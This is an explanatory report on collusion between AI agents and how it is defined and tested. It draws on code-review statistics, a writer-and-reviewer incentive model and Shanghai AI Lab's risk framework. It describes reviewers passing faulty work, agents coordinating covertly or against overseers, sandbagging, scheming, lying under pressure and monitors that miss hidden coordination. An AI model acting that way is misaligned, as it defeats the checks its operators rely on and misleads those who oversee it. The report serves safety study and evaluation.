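# Collusion between AI models: what it means as a safety risk and how it is tested

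## Background: groups of AI agents and the testing of frontier models

Collusion between AI models is coordination between two or more of them that goes against the rules or aims of those they serve and harms others. It can only happen where models interact. In the first years of chatbots they mostly didn't, because each conversation was between one person and one model. That changed when companies turned models into agents and had them work in groups.

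An agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes a series of actions by itself. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a command line or a customer database. The model writes its next action as text, and a surrounding program executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the job ends or a limit stops it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In those sessions, one instruction from a person led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

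### How agents work together

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment and can affect or message one another. They may be copies of one model with different instructions, or different models from different companies. The usual reason to have several agents is to divide the work. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists planners, executors and critics as typical roles.

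Anything that carries one agent's output into another agent's input is a communication channel. The simplest is a shared channel, such as a board or chat that every agent reads and writes, which leaves a single log for a person to check. Direct messages pass between only two agents, so the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the number of agents (ten agents have 45 pairs, a hundred have 4,950). Shared files are easier to overlook, because two agents that edit the same code base can leave each other notes in comments or file names without any program recording a message. When one agent reviews another's work, its verdicts are also messages. An agent that has received twenty approvals and rejections has learned something about what its reviewer lets through, even if the designer gave the two no other way to communicate.

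Groups of AI agents can do good work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

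### How common such groups are

The best public counts of AI systems reviewing AI work come from software, because so many programmers work in the open on GitHub, a site where they store code and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and someone other than its writer customarily reads it before it is accepted. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) traced 2.83 million pull requests to AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 208,145 cases the same product, most often GitHub's Copilot, had both written and reviewed the code. The practice grew from fewer than a hundred pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. The counts cover only public code, and they are lower bounds because agents do not always leave a signature. A person may also have read any of these pull requests.

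*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people review agents' pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, AI reviewers worked alone on 59%, humans worked alone on 10%, and both took part in 31%. A person therefore left a recorded review on about one agent-written pull request in six. This slightly overstates human review, because 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than judgments of the code. AI reviewers appeared much more often in this sample than in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's (on 35% of pull requests against 8.8%). Better-known projects may install such tools more readily, but the two teams also drew their samples and identified agents differently.

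AI reviewers also check much of the code that humans write. Duma and colleagues looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans. Among the pull requests that were reviewed, AI alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written ones and 53% of the human-written ones. The gap was wider for human-only review, which covered 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones.

A growing share of repositories review at least some of the pull requests that AI agents submit. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. AI review grew quickly over the same months, so AI presumably does a fair part of the new reviewing.

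Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers missed and that led to past incidents on its website. The volume of code is another reason to automate review. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review had already become the bottleneck at the company. By August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

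Other figures are smaller or less reliable. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up only 5% of the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic classified, but the analysis left out sessions that run without a person present, which probably include most groups of agents. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026* relays Databricks' findings that 19% of organizations in its customer records had deployed any agents, and that multi-agent systems grew 327% in four months. Databricks has a product to sell, and without a starting level, the growth rate could describe very few systems.

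*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents. Of the 22 who answered the question about combining models, 59% used several in one system, though these systems were not necessarily groups of agents. In interviews, teams gave reasons such as sending simple subtasks to a smaller model to save money, adding a speech model, or keeping an old model running beside its replacement. Of 31 respondents, 52% used a model to judge outputs, and every interviewed team that did so also kept human reviewers. The answers date from 2025, and the researchers warn against reading them as estimates of prevalence. On this evidence, using one model to check another is common in software but still a minority practice in most other fields that have been studied.

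### A writer and a reviewer

Suppose a company runs two agents, a writer that completes tasks and a reviewer that approves or rejects each one. Each agent earns 10 points for every approved task and nothing for a rejected one, and rejected tasks can't be retried. Seventy percent of the tasks deserve approval.

If the reviewer judges honestly and makes no mistakes, it approves 70 tasks in 100, and each agent earns an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points per task. If it approves everything, each agent earns 10 points per task, but the company receives 30 faulty tasks in every 100 that it believes someone has checked.

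| What the reviewer does | Approved per 100 tasks | Average points per task, each agent | Faulty tasks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 70 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Judges honestly, misses one faulty task in ten | 73 | 7.3 | 3 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 10.0 | 30 |

The scoring rule creates this incentive, so it exists even if neither agent has bad intentions. The agents also do not need to communicate about it, because the reviewer gains from approving a faulty task whatever the writer does.

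The middle row shows how a pair could drift toward the bottom one without any plan. Each mistake adds 10 points if it is too lenient and subtracts 10 if it is too strict. If the company then trains the reviewer by reinforcing whatever behaviour scored higher, the training favours leniency, whether or not the model represents the idea of cheating. If the points appear only in the agents' instructions, the incentive has a weaker effect, which depends on how the model has learned to treat such instructions. Points are of no use to a language model in themselves, so testing is needed to find out whether a given model follows the incentive in the set-up.

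The company could change the reviewer's incentives by having a human auditor recheck a share *p* of approved tasks and deduct *F* points from the reviewer for each faulty one. Approving a faulty task would then earn the reviewer 10 − *pF* points on average, and rejecting it would earn nothing, so honest review earns more points once *pF* exceeds 10. An auditor who rechecks one task in ten must deduct more than 100 points for each faulty one, and an auditor who rechecks one in a thousand must deduct more than 10,000. Giving the reviewer the same number of points whatever it decides would remove the incentive to approve faulty tasks, but also any reward for doing the job well.

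### Why the checker's independence matters

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. If 30 of every 100 tasks are faulty, an honest reviewer that misses one faulty task in ten lets 3 through. Adding a second reviewer that also misses one in ten, but independently of the first, reduces that to 0.3. A second copy of the first reviewer has the same blind spot, so 3 still get through. If both reviewers approve everything, for whatever reason, all 30 get through, and the company's records look better than before because each task has two approvals.

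Many AI safety measures use one model to grade another's answers, monitor its actions or read its code for hidden flaws, and the developer counts the check as a separate barrier. Shared weaknesses already make that barrier less reliable, even without coordination between the models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that AI authors and reviewers may fail in the same places when they rely on related models, training sources, prompts or tools, and that models acting as judges may favour text resembling their own. Their data cannot show whether this happens on GitHub, because the public record identifies the product but seldom the underlying model, and nobody has marked which pull requests contain real defects. The one hint in the data points mildly the other way, since three of four AI reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on code from their own product than on code from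 others. But the difference came mostly from a small number of heavily commented pull requests, the two groups of pull requests differed in other ways, and the number of comments is a poor measure of whether a reviewer would have caught a serious bug.

Human reviewers depend on automated monitors to fail independently of the agents they watch, and the volume of agent activity makes this dependence harder to avoid. On Anthropic's internal platform, an automated monitor screens every agent action before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or some 20,000. A second system examines activity afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human. No staff of ordinary size could read all the flagged transcripts.

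### Testing frontier models: capability, propensity and thresholds

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier risk evaluation checks, usually before release, whether such a model could or would cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers run most of these tests themselves, but outside groups run some. One such group is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that split off from another AI safety organization in 2023 to provide credible third-party evaluations, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

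Evaluators measure both a model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries or is told to, and its propensity, which is how often it does something when it is free not to. To measure capability, testers give the model clear instructions and good tools and count its successes. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, since better instructions might have worked. To measure propensity, testers set up a situation in which the behaviour is possible but not requested, and count how often it occurs. The rate depends on the situation as much as on the model, and estimating a low rate takes many trials. If a behaviour never appears in 100 runs, its true rate could still be nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

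METR measured the longest software tasks that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete at 16 hours of human work or more. In observed use, a person using Claude Code typically steps in after about ten actions. This mostly reflects how people choose to work, rather than restraint by the model.

For a capability test, the evaluator tells the writer and the reviewer to get faulty tasks approved without the company noticing, and counts how many they get past an inspector. For a propensity test, the evaluator gives them their ordinary job and scoring rule, says nothing about cheating, and counts the faulty tasks the reviewer approves. The evaluator also needs to compare that count with the same reviewer's count on a flat rate. If the reviewer approves just as many faulty tasks on a flat rate, the scoring rule doesn't explain the approvals, and the reviewer is probably missing the faults.

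A threshold is a level of capability or behaviour that a developer or regulator sets before a test and ties to a consequence, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to training. It is set in advance because people who already have a finished model and a launch date tend to find reasons to accept a bad result. For example, a company might decide that if the reviewer approves more than 2% of faulty tasks, it will not be used unsupervised. Without a threshold, nobody is obliged to act if an evaluator finds a rate of 6%.

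Nearly all of this testing was developed for single models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* of February 2025, which introduced a long study of the risks from interacting agents, said that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact. Hu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise found no standard benchmarks for what models can do in groups.

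Their own experiment suggests that a developer cannot infer how well a model coordinates from its ordinary benchmark scores. It tested 41 open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, released between 2023 and 2025, on both standard subjects and questions about understanding and working with others. Between the first and third Qwen generations, the accuracy of models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 0.23 to 0.64 on mathematics, coding and science, but only from 0.44 to 0.55 on questions about what others believe and feel. On questions about planning jointly with a partner, models of that size stayed between 0.2 and 0.35 through most of the generations tested. These were written questions put to one model at a time, and the models are well behind the strongest of 2026, so the results do not show how well today's agents coordinate.

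Thresholds set for single models are also hard to apply to groups of agents. A score on a chemistry test measures one model, and that model's developer can answer for it. The rate at which a reviewer passes faulty work can depend on the reviewer, the writer, the channel between them and the scoring rule. The writer and the reviewer may come from different companies, while a third company sets the scoring rule, and each could truthfully report that its own part had passed every test.

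## What counts as collusion

Researchers agree that collusion between AI models takes at least two of them, but disagree about much else, such as whether it must be secret or intentional. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study introduced by the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that there is no universal definition and defines collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

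They distinguish collusion from two other ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, the agents share an objective but fail to coordinate their actions to achieve it. To illustrate this, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. In conflict, the agents' objectives overlap only in part, and the outcome could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. For example, agents that share a lake might fish it empty. On a 2024 benchmark of such problems, the best models sustained the shared resource in only 54% of runs.

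Agents that collude cooperate successfully in ways people don't want. Progress in AI will probably reduce miscoordination, since better models communicate better. But it may make conflict and collusion worse, because in both, the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

Whether cooperation is unwanted depends on what the agents are for. A reviewer that helps a writer improve its draft is doing its job if the company set the two up as a team, but has failed as a check if it was supposed to audit the writer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. The short definition does not solve this problem, because it does not specify who must object to the cooperation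 or on what grounds.

### Narrower definitions

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration between two or more AI agents that circumvents or violates a system designer's rules, protocols or intended objectives and "benefits the colluding parties at the expense of others". Agents may collude explicitly, for instance through direct messages or central control, or tacitly, such as by observation and imitation.

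*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as agents coordinating their actions in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules and so compromise the system's objectives. This definition does not require secrecy. The paper uses "secret collusion" only for agents that do this through hidden channels disguised as innocent communication. Its tests found that the models of 2024 had only a limited ability to communicate covertly, but that this ability was growing quickly as models became more capable. "Secret collusion" can also mean, more broadly, any collusion that the agents hide. In that sense, two agents that agree on a false story for an auditor are colluding secretly even if they have not disguised any messages.

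Idowu and colleagues take the usual definition of collusion from the economists Chassang and Ortner. Under this definition, several actors collude when they depart from prescribed rules or norms in a coordinated way to gain an advantage at the expense of others. Economists call collusion explicit when firms communicate, for instance in meetings or written agreements, and tacit when they cooperate by observing and matching each other's moves.

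Competition law generally defines collusion more narrowly than economists do. It punishes agreements and contacts between rivals, but usually not firms that only watch and follow each other's prices. In 2025, the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's employees, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up markets. A competition lawyer would look for evidence of such contact, but an economist may call an outcome collusive without it.

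*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) takes a more mathematical approach, using the agents' scores instead of rules. As *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains, this approach starts from three common components of collusion: secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at others' expense. It drops the first two because the harm is the same without them. Suppose a group of agents could behave in two ways, A and B. B is collusive relative to A if at least two agents score higher under B than under A while at least one other agent, the victim, scores lower. A stronger version also requires both A and B to be stable, meaning that no agent could raise its score by changing only its own behaviour.

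Rose and colleagues think this leaves out something essential. They define collusion as requiring that all members of the group have communicated and that the communication lead each of them to take a harmful action. The system's operator decides what is harmful, regardless of what the agents gain or lose.

Two other definitions mention neither secrecy nor intention. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes collusion as a coalition of agents pursuing secondary goals and degrading the whole group's objective. The LessWrong post *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines it as an agent failing to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents.

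| Definition | Coordination | Breached rule or aim | Cost to others | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Collaboration, explicit or tacit | The designer's rules or objectives | Required, with a benefit to the colluders | Required |
| Hammond and colleagues | Cooperation | The cooperation must be unwanted | Not required | Not required |
| Motwani and colleagues, collusion | Coordinated actions | The designer's intended rules | To the system's objectives | Not required |
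| Motwani and colleagues, secret collusion | Coordinated actions and hidden communication | The designer's intended rules | To the system's objectives | Required |
| Economists, as cited by Idowu and colleagues | Coordinated departure, explicit or tacit | Rules or norms | Required, with an advantage to the colluders | Not required |
| Competition law, in general | Agreement or contact between rivals | The law | To competition | Not required |
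| Foxabbott and colleagues | A joint change in behaviour | Not required | Required, with a gain for each colluder | Not required |
| Rose and colleagues | Communication, including observing past actions | Actions the operator judges harmful | To other agents or outsiders | Not required |
| Nakamura and colleagues | A coalition | The group's joint objective | To the joint objective | Not required |
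| *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* | Interaction | The agent's assigned role | Not required | Not required |

### Coordination or coincidence

Two copies of one model that overlook the same bug do as much damage as two that agree to ignore it. Most of the definitions exclude the first case because the copies aren't cooperating. Hammond and colleagues point out that two systems' choices can be correlated because of a common cause, which here is the copies' shared training. The score-based definition, however, can count this accident as collusion. If both copies earn points for approvals, missing the bug gives them higher scores than spotting it would have, at the company's expense.

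An experiment can often distinguish coordination between two copies of a model from coincidental agreement. The evaluator replaces one copy with a different model. If the agreement was a coincidence, the remaining copy should behave as before, given the same inputs. If the copies were coordinating, its behaviour should change when its partner's does.

Copies that reason about each other are a harder case. Hammond and colleagues describe an agent that faces a very similar one, concludes that the other will probably make the same choice, and so expects cooperation in return if it cooperates. Two copies that inspect the same work could each pass a faulty task for this reason, without exchanging a message or ever having seen the other act. Rose and colleagues' definition would exclude them because they don't communicate. Shanghai AI Lab's definition might include them, since it gives observation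 and imitation only as examples of tacit collusion. It seems reasonable to call this coordination, because each copy's choice depends on what it believes about the other. An evaluator could check for that dependence by telling one copy that its partner is a different model and seeing whether its verdicts change.

The writer and the reviewer from the earlier example, which end up with every task approved without discussing it, may or may not be colluding. If the reviewer is only following the scoring rule and the writer works as it always did, one agent is exploiting a badly designed reward. Under the score-based definition, the writer would still count as a colluder if the company counts as a victim, because the writer's score rises even though it has done nothing differently. The stronger version of that definition would not apply, because honest review was never stable, since the reviewer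 could always score higher by becoming lenient on its own.

The reviewer's leniency becomes tacit collusion when the writer and reviewer start responding to each other. The writer might notice that faulty work passes and stop checking it, so that the share of good tasks falls from 70% to, say, 50%. The reviewer might approve this writer's faulty tasks but reject the same faults in work from an unfamiliar agent. Giving the reviewer a different writer's work would reveal this favouritism, because a reviewer that was lenient only for the points would approve every writer's work.

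Even then, the pair would lack most of what sustains a cartel. Idowu and colleagues explain that firms collude more easily when a few of them meet repeatedly and newcomers find it hard to enter the market. For the collusion to last, the firms must also be able to detect cheating and credibly threaten to punish it, because each could gain by breaking the arrangement. The reviewer needs no such threat, since it would lose points by becoming honest. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that typical definitions assume parties with a selfish reason to compete, whereas AI systems may also collude because their interests already complement each other.

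Suppose the reviewer sees that the writer has made a forbidden change and approves it to protect the writer, without the writer knowing. This is hardly a "collaboration between two or more" agents. It also doesn't meet Rose and colleagues' definition, because no communication led the writer to make the change. It would meet the score-based definition if both agents gained, and the LessWrong definition if reading the writer's work led the reviewer to abandon its role. It is probably better described as deception by one agent, at least until the writer learns of the protection and begins to rely on it. Either way, the company has lost its check on the writer, so an evaluator who looked only for mutual arrangements would miss a serious failure.

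### Whose rules, and whose loss

Suppose a fraudster runs ten agents on a social network and orders them to work together to cheat the network's users. The agents are colluding if collusion means breaking the rules of whoever designed the platform, but not if it means breaking the rules of the people they serve, because they are loyally following the fraudster's orders. Under the second definition, the human is the conspirator.

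Shanghai AI Lab's definition fits the second reading, since it refers to a system designer and counts central control as a form of explicit collusion. In the lab's test, malicious agents all receive the same harmful objective and can decide whether to work together. This test is useful to a platform, which must stop the fraud no matter who ordered it. A developer can learn from it whether its models are able and willing to coordinate when told to do harm, but little about whether they would coordinate against their own user's wishes. It therefore helps when reports of collusion name the party whose rules the agents broke.

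The victim also has to be identified, because it may not be an agent. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents set up communication channels that nobody had intended and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No agent was worse off. The score-based definition requires victims to be players in the game, so it could cover the attack only if someone added Hugging Face as a player and decided how to score its losses. Letting the operator or the injured party identify the harm is simpler, but then whether something counts as collusion depends on their judgment.

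Requiring that someone be made worse off also excludes trivial cases. If two agents agree to skip a formatting step that a later program repeats anyway, they have coordinated and broken a rule. Hammond and colleagues' definition could count this as collusion if the designer objected, but Shanghai AI Lab's would not, because no one is worse off.

### Secrecy

Suppose several agents agree in plain English, in a channel their supervisors can read, to skip the safety tests their company requires. Read literally, Shanghai AI Lab's definition excludes this agreement because it is not secret. Motwani and colleagues would call it collusion but not secret collusion. Most of the other definitions would cover it too.

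There is a case for counting only secret agreements as collusion. A person or a monitoring program can catch an agreement made in the open, but a hidden one defeats that oversight, so a framework for severe risks might reasonably focus on hidden agreements. Human colluders usually have good reason to hide as well. According to Idowu and colleagues, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to, which suggests that the authorities value information that is hard to get by other means.

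But firms also coordinate in public. The same researchers report that the European Commission found container shipping companies signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission did not fine them, but it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. An open channel also protects a company only if someone is monitoring it. If as few transcripts reach a human as on Anthropic's internal platform, agents could do a great deal in readable text without any person seeing it.

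Shanghai AI Lab's definition requires secrecy but also includes tacit collusion, and the two seem hard to reconcile. Agents that collude by watching and imitating each other have no message to hide, and their actions may be fully visible, as with pricing programs that keep prices high without communicating. If "secret" means that the agents conceal their coordination, tacit collusion counts only when they also try to disguise the pattern. If it means only that the designer has not noticed, tacit collusion can easily count, but it would stop being collusion once an engineer recognized it in the log, even though what the agents had done would not have changed. "Secret" could also mean "unauthorized", but that would be redundant because the definition already requires the agents to violate the designer's rules or aims.

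The lab does not seem to rely on secrecy much in practice, since its simulated platform for testing collusion allows public cooperation as well as covert planning. It is clearer to treat secrecy as Motwani and colleagues do, as an additional property that makes collusion more dangerous but doesn't determine whether it has occurred.

The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion is also less clear for AI agents than for firms. Hammond and colleagues warn that it may break down when agents communicate in ways very different from ours. A reviewer's approval, for example, is both an action and a message to the writer. Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition includes much of what economists would call tacit collusion. Two research teams could therefore agree on what happened in a run but classify it differently. Readers can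 compare such studies only if each team reports which channels the agents had and whether any message proposed working together.

### Whether collusion requires intention

In ordinary speech, collusion is intentional. The economists' definition suggests the same, since it refers to an advantage that the actors set out to obtain. Shanghai AI Lab is less consistent. It defines collusion as collaboration that "aims to subvert the system's goals", but then warns that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent.

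The argument for requiring intention is that it distinguishes conspiracies from accidents, and guilty parties from bystanders. But it is hard to determine what an AI system intends. Hammond and colleagues think it may be hard to say that simpler systems, such as trading algorithms, intend to collude at all. Idowu and colleagues say that with language models it is nearly impossible to prove whether an agent meant to coordinate or arrived by chance at a behaviour that benefited it.

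Motwani and colleagues show how secret collusion could arise without any special intent to deceive. They divide an agent's objective into a primary goal and conditions on how the agent may achieve it, with a penalty if it is caught breaking them. Suppose honest work earns 7 points and collusion earns 10, with 5 points deducted if the collusion is detected. Open collusion then earns only 5 points, while undetected collusion keeps all 10, so training that reinforces high scores would favour undetected collusion. The paper also concludes that honest work beats open collusion, but this does not follow from its assumptions unless the penalty is larger than the gain from colluding. With a deduction of only 2 points, open collusion would earn 8 points, more than honest work.

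Foxabbott and colleagues gave the simplest argument against requiring intention, which is that the harm exists whether or not anyone intended it. Rose and colleagues object that the score-based definition reintroduces intention, because it requires knowing what each agent values, and language models may have no coherent preferences. The objection seems too strong when a designer awards the points, since an agent's score can rise without the agent wanting anything. It is more persuasive outside games, where there is often no agreed score.

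In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) avoid most of this difficulty by having agents play games with known rewards, where the score-based definition applies directly. They record whether an agent accepts a secret advantage that the offer describes as unfair, and separately measure how such advantages affect the players' scores. Researchers can observe and count acceptances without a theory of what the model wants.

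Two copies of a model with the same blind spot can cause harm and break a rule without colluding. Rose and colleagues' full definition therefore includes a causal condition, that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. For practical use they drop this condition, because an investigator can't always rerun events without the messages, and require only that communication and harmful action occur together. This risks counting as collusion cases where agents discussed something unrelated and later broke the same rule independently.

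In a controlled test, an evaluator can usually do better by running the agents again with the channel closed or with a different partner. Nobody can do that with a human cartel, and it is often impractical with deployed agents because their surroundings keep changing. Where it is possible, rerunning the agents shows whether they acted as they did because of each other, which is much of what people want to know when they ask about intention.

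It does not show why an agent responds to its partner in that way, and the reason still matters for choosing a remedy. If a reviewer is lenient because approvals earn points, the company can change how it awards points. But a reviewer with a hidden goal that the writer's success happens to serve may find another way to help the writer under the new rule.

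## Collusion, strategic deception and scheming in the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Lab assesses hidden goals and collusion as separate risks, although a model that reviews another model's work may both have a hidden goal and secretly cooperate with the model it reviews. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how to identify, assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models. The lab's technical report of the same month applied the framework to 18 models and rated the risk from strategic deception and scheming, but not from collusion.

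### Categories, lines and zones

The framework groups risks by what sets them off, which its developers call the threat source. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, lists four categories:

- Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders who exploit a model.
- Loss-of-control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine control. In the worst case, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
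- Accident risks come from human error or a model's misjudgment, for instance in critical infrastructure.
- Systemic risks come from a mismatch between AI and the social, economic and institutional arrangements around it, and go beyond what any individual model's capabilities directly cause.

Users of the Shanghai framework analyze a particular risk by looking at the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, a method called E-T-C analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines all three. This document, written jointly by Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, adapts version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework to models whose weights anyone can download.

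The deployment environment includes the field of use, the users, the regulations and the available oversight. It can change the risk even when the model stays the same. The threat source may be a malicious person, a flaw in the model, a human mistake or behaviour that emerges as the model interacts with its surroundings. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Analysts focus mainly on bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm is possible.

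A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Each scenario has its own environment, threat source and capability. For an AI that reviews software in a power station, the red line might be a disabled safety system, and the yellow line might be that the AI knowingly approves faulty code when it expects no audit.

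The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can put a green-zone model into routine use with continuous monitoring. For a yellow-zone model, it has to strengthen the safeguards and control deployment. For a red-zone model, it has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The lab also follows the AI-45° Law, the idea that capability and safety should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees. It therefore measured the 18 models' general capabilities, using 12 benchmarks for skills such as coding and mathematics, as well as their behavior in the risk tests. The relationship between risk and capability matters for collusion.

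### The seven areas

The table lists the areas the lab assessed in July 2025 and shows which it assessed again in version 1.5 of the report, in February 2026.

| Area | What the lab tested | Result, July 2025 | Assessed again, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking challenges and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, and finding errors in laboratory protocols | Most models might be in the yellow zone | No |
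| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and models | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberate underperformance | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | Appearing aligned while secretly pursuing another objective | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
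| Collusion | Fraud by groups of agents | No zone | No |

Shanghai AI Lab's main finding was that every model was in the green or yellow zone and none had crossed a red line. This finding covers only six of the seven areas because collusion has no red line. The lab still scored models on collusion, and it reported that newer models' safety scores were gradually declining in cyber offense, persuasion and collusion. It asked researchers to pay more attention to all three.

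### Deception and scheming by one model

A model deceives strategically when it misleads people in pursuit of a goal, whoever set that goal. It schemes when it covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not give it. A sales agent that hides a product's defect on its operator's orders deceives customers but doesn't scheme. An agent that secretly uses its employer's computers for its own project is scheming, though it may not have to lie if nobody asks what it is doing.

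In the lab's test of dishonesty under pressure, a lie is a statement that contradicts the model's own beliefs and that the model intends a person to accept as true. An evaluator therefore needs at least two answers from the same model, one to a neutral question that shows what it believes and one to a question that comes with an instruction or incentive to say something else. A model that gives the right sales figure when asked neutrally and a wrong one to please a client is lying, while one that gives the same wrong figure both times is mistaken.

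The other test is for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during evaluation or training to hide what it can do, often to avoid more oversight. Here too, the evaluator compares the model with itself. If the model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, but only 50 after reading that a score above 60 would delay its release, it has probably held back. To test for collusion, the evaluator also has to vary the model's partner.

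Sandbagging is closer to scheming than lying under pressure, since a model that lies because its operator pressured it is serving someone else's goal. The closest description of scheming, however, is in the area called uncontrolled AI R&D. There, Shanghai AI Lab looks for models that appear to share their developers' objective while secretly optimizing for another, which researchers call a mesa-objective. In version 1.5, the lab lists this experiment as a "deceptive alignment evaluation".

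In 2025, some reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before they answer) crossed the yellow line for deception and scheming, while no model crossed it for uncontrolled AI R&D. A yellow rating for deception and scheming is evidence that a model lies or holds back in some circumstances, but it is weaker evidence that the model has an aim of its own.

Deception and scheming fit best under loss of control. The lab states that its seven areas span misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. A model that hides its abilities from evaluators undermines control in the sense AI45Lab describes. The red lines in version 2.0 also support this classification, since Tse and colleagues list loss of control among the areas that have red lines but do not list deception separately.

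### Collusion as a systemic risk

AI45Lab classifies collusion as a systemic risk, but its own test fits that category poorly. In the test, a group of agents tries to defraud people on a simulated social platform. Under the framework, agents working for a fraudster are a case of misuse, because the threat source is a malicious outsider. Agents that band together to escape supervision would belong under loss of control, which the lab defines as involving "one or more" AI systems. Collusion is most clearly systemic when it results from how people have arranged the agents, for example when a writer agent and a reviewer agent both earn points for approvals.

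An E-T-C analysis of the fraud and of the writer and reviewer might look like this:

| | Agents working for a fraudster | A writer and a reviewer in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | A platform with many potential victims and few identity checks | Points for every approval, and rare audits |
| Threat source | The fraudster | The scoring rule, or the agents' adaptation to each other |
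| Enabling capability | Impersonating people, persuading them and dividing up the work | Knowing which faults will pass, and hiding favouritism from an auditor |

In the company, a change in the environment can reverse the reviewer's incentive even if neither model changes. Under the earlier scoring rule, with a deduction of 200 points for each faulty approval an auditor finds, a reviewer that passes a faulty task loses 10 points on average if the auditor rechecks one approval in ten, but gains 8 if the auditor rechecks one in a hundred. The company could not find out which situation it is in by testing the models alone.

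Some of the capabilities that enable collusion are easier to measure, and AI45Lab has already measured a few under other headings. Its post *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* reports success rates of 65% to 94% for models that tried to manipulate votes. An agent that can persuade others how to vote has some of the ability it would need to recruit them. But persuasion isn't collusion, because the persuaded agent may gain nothing and may not know what it is helping with.

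### Why collusion has no zone

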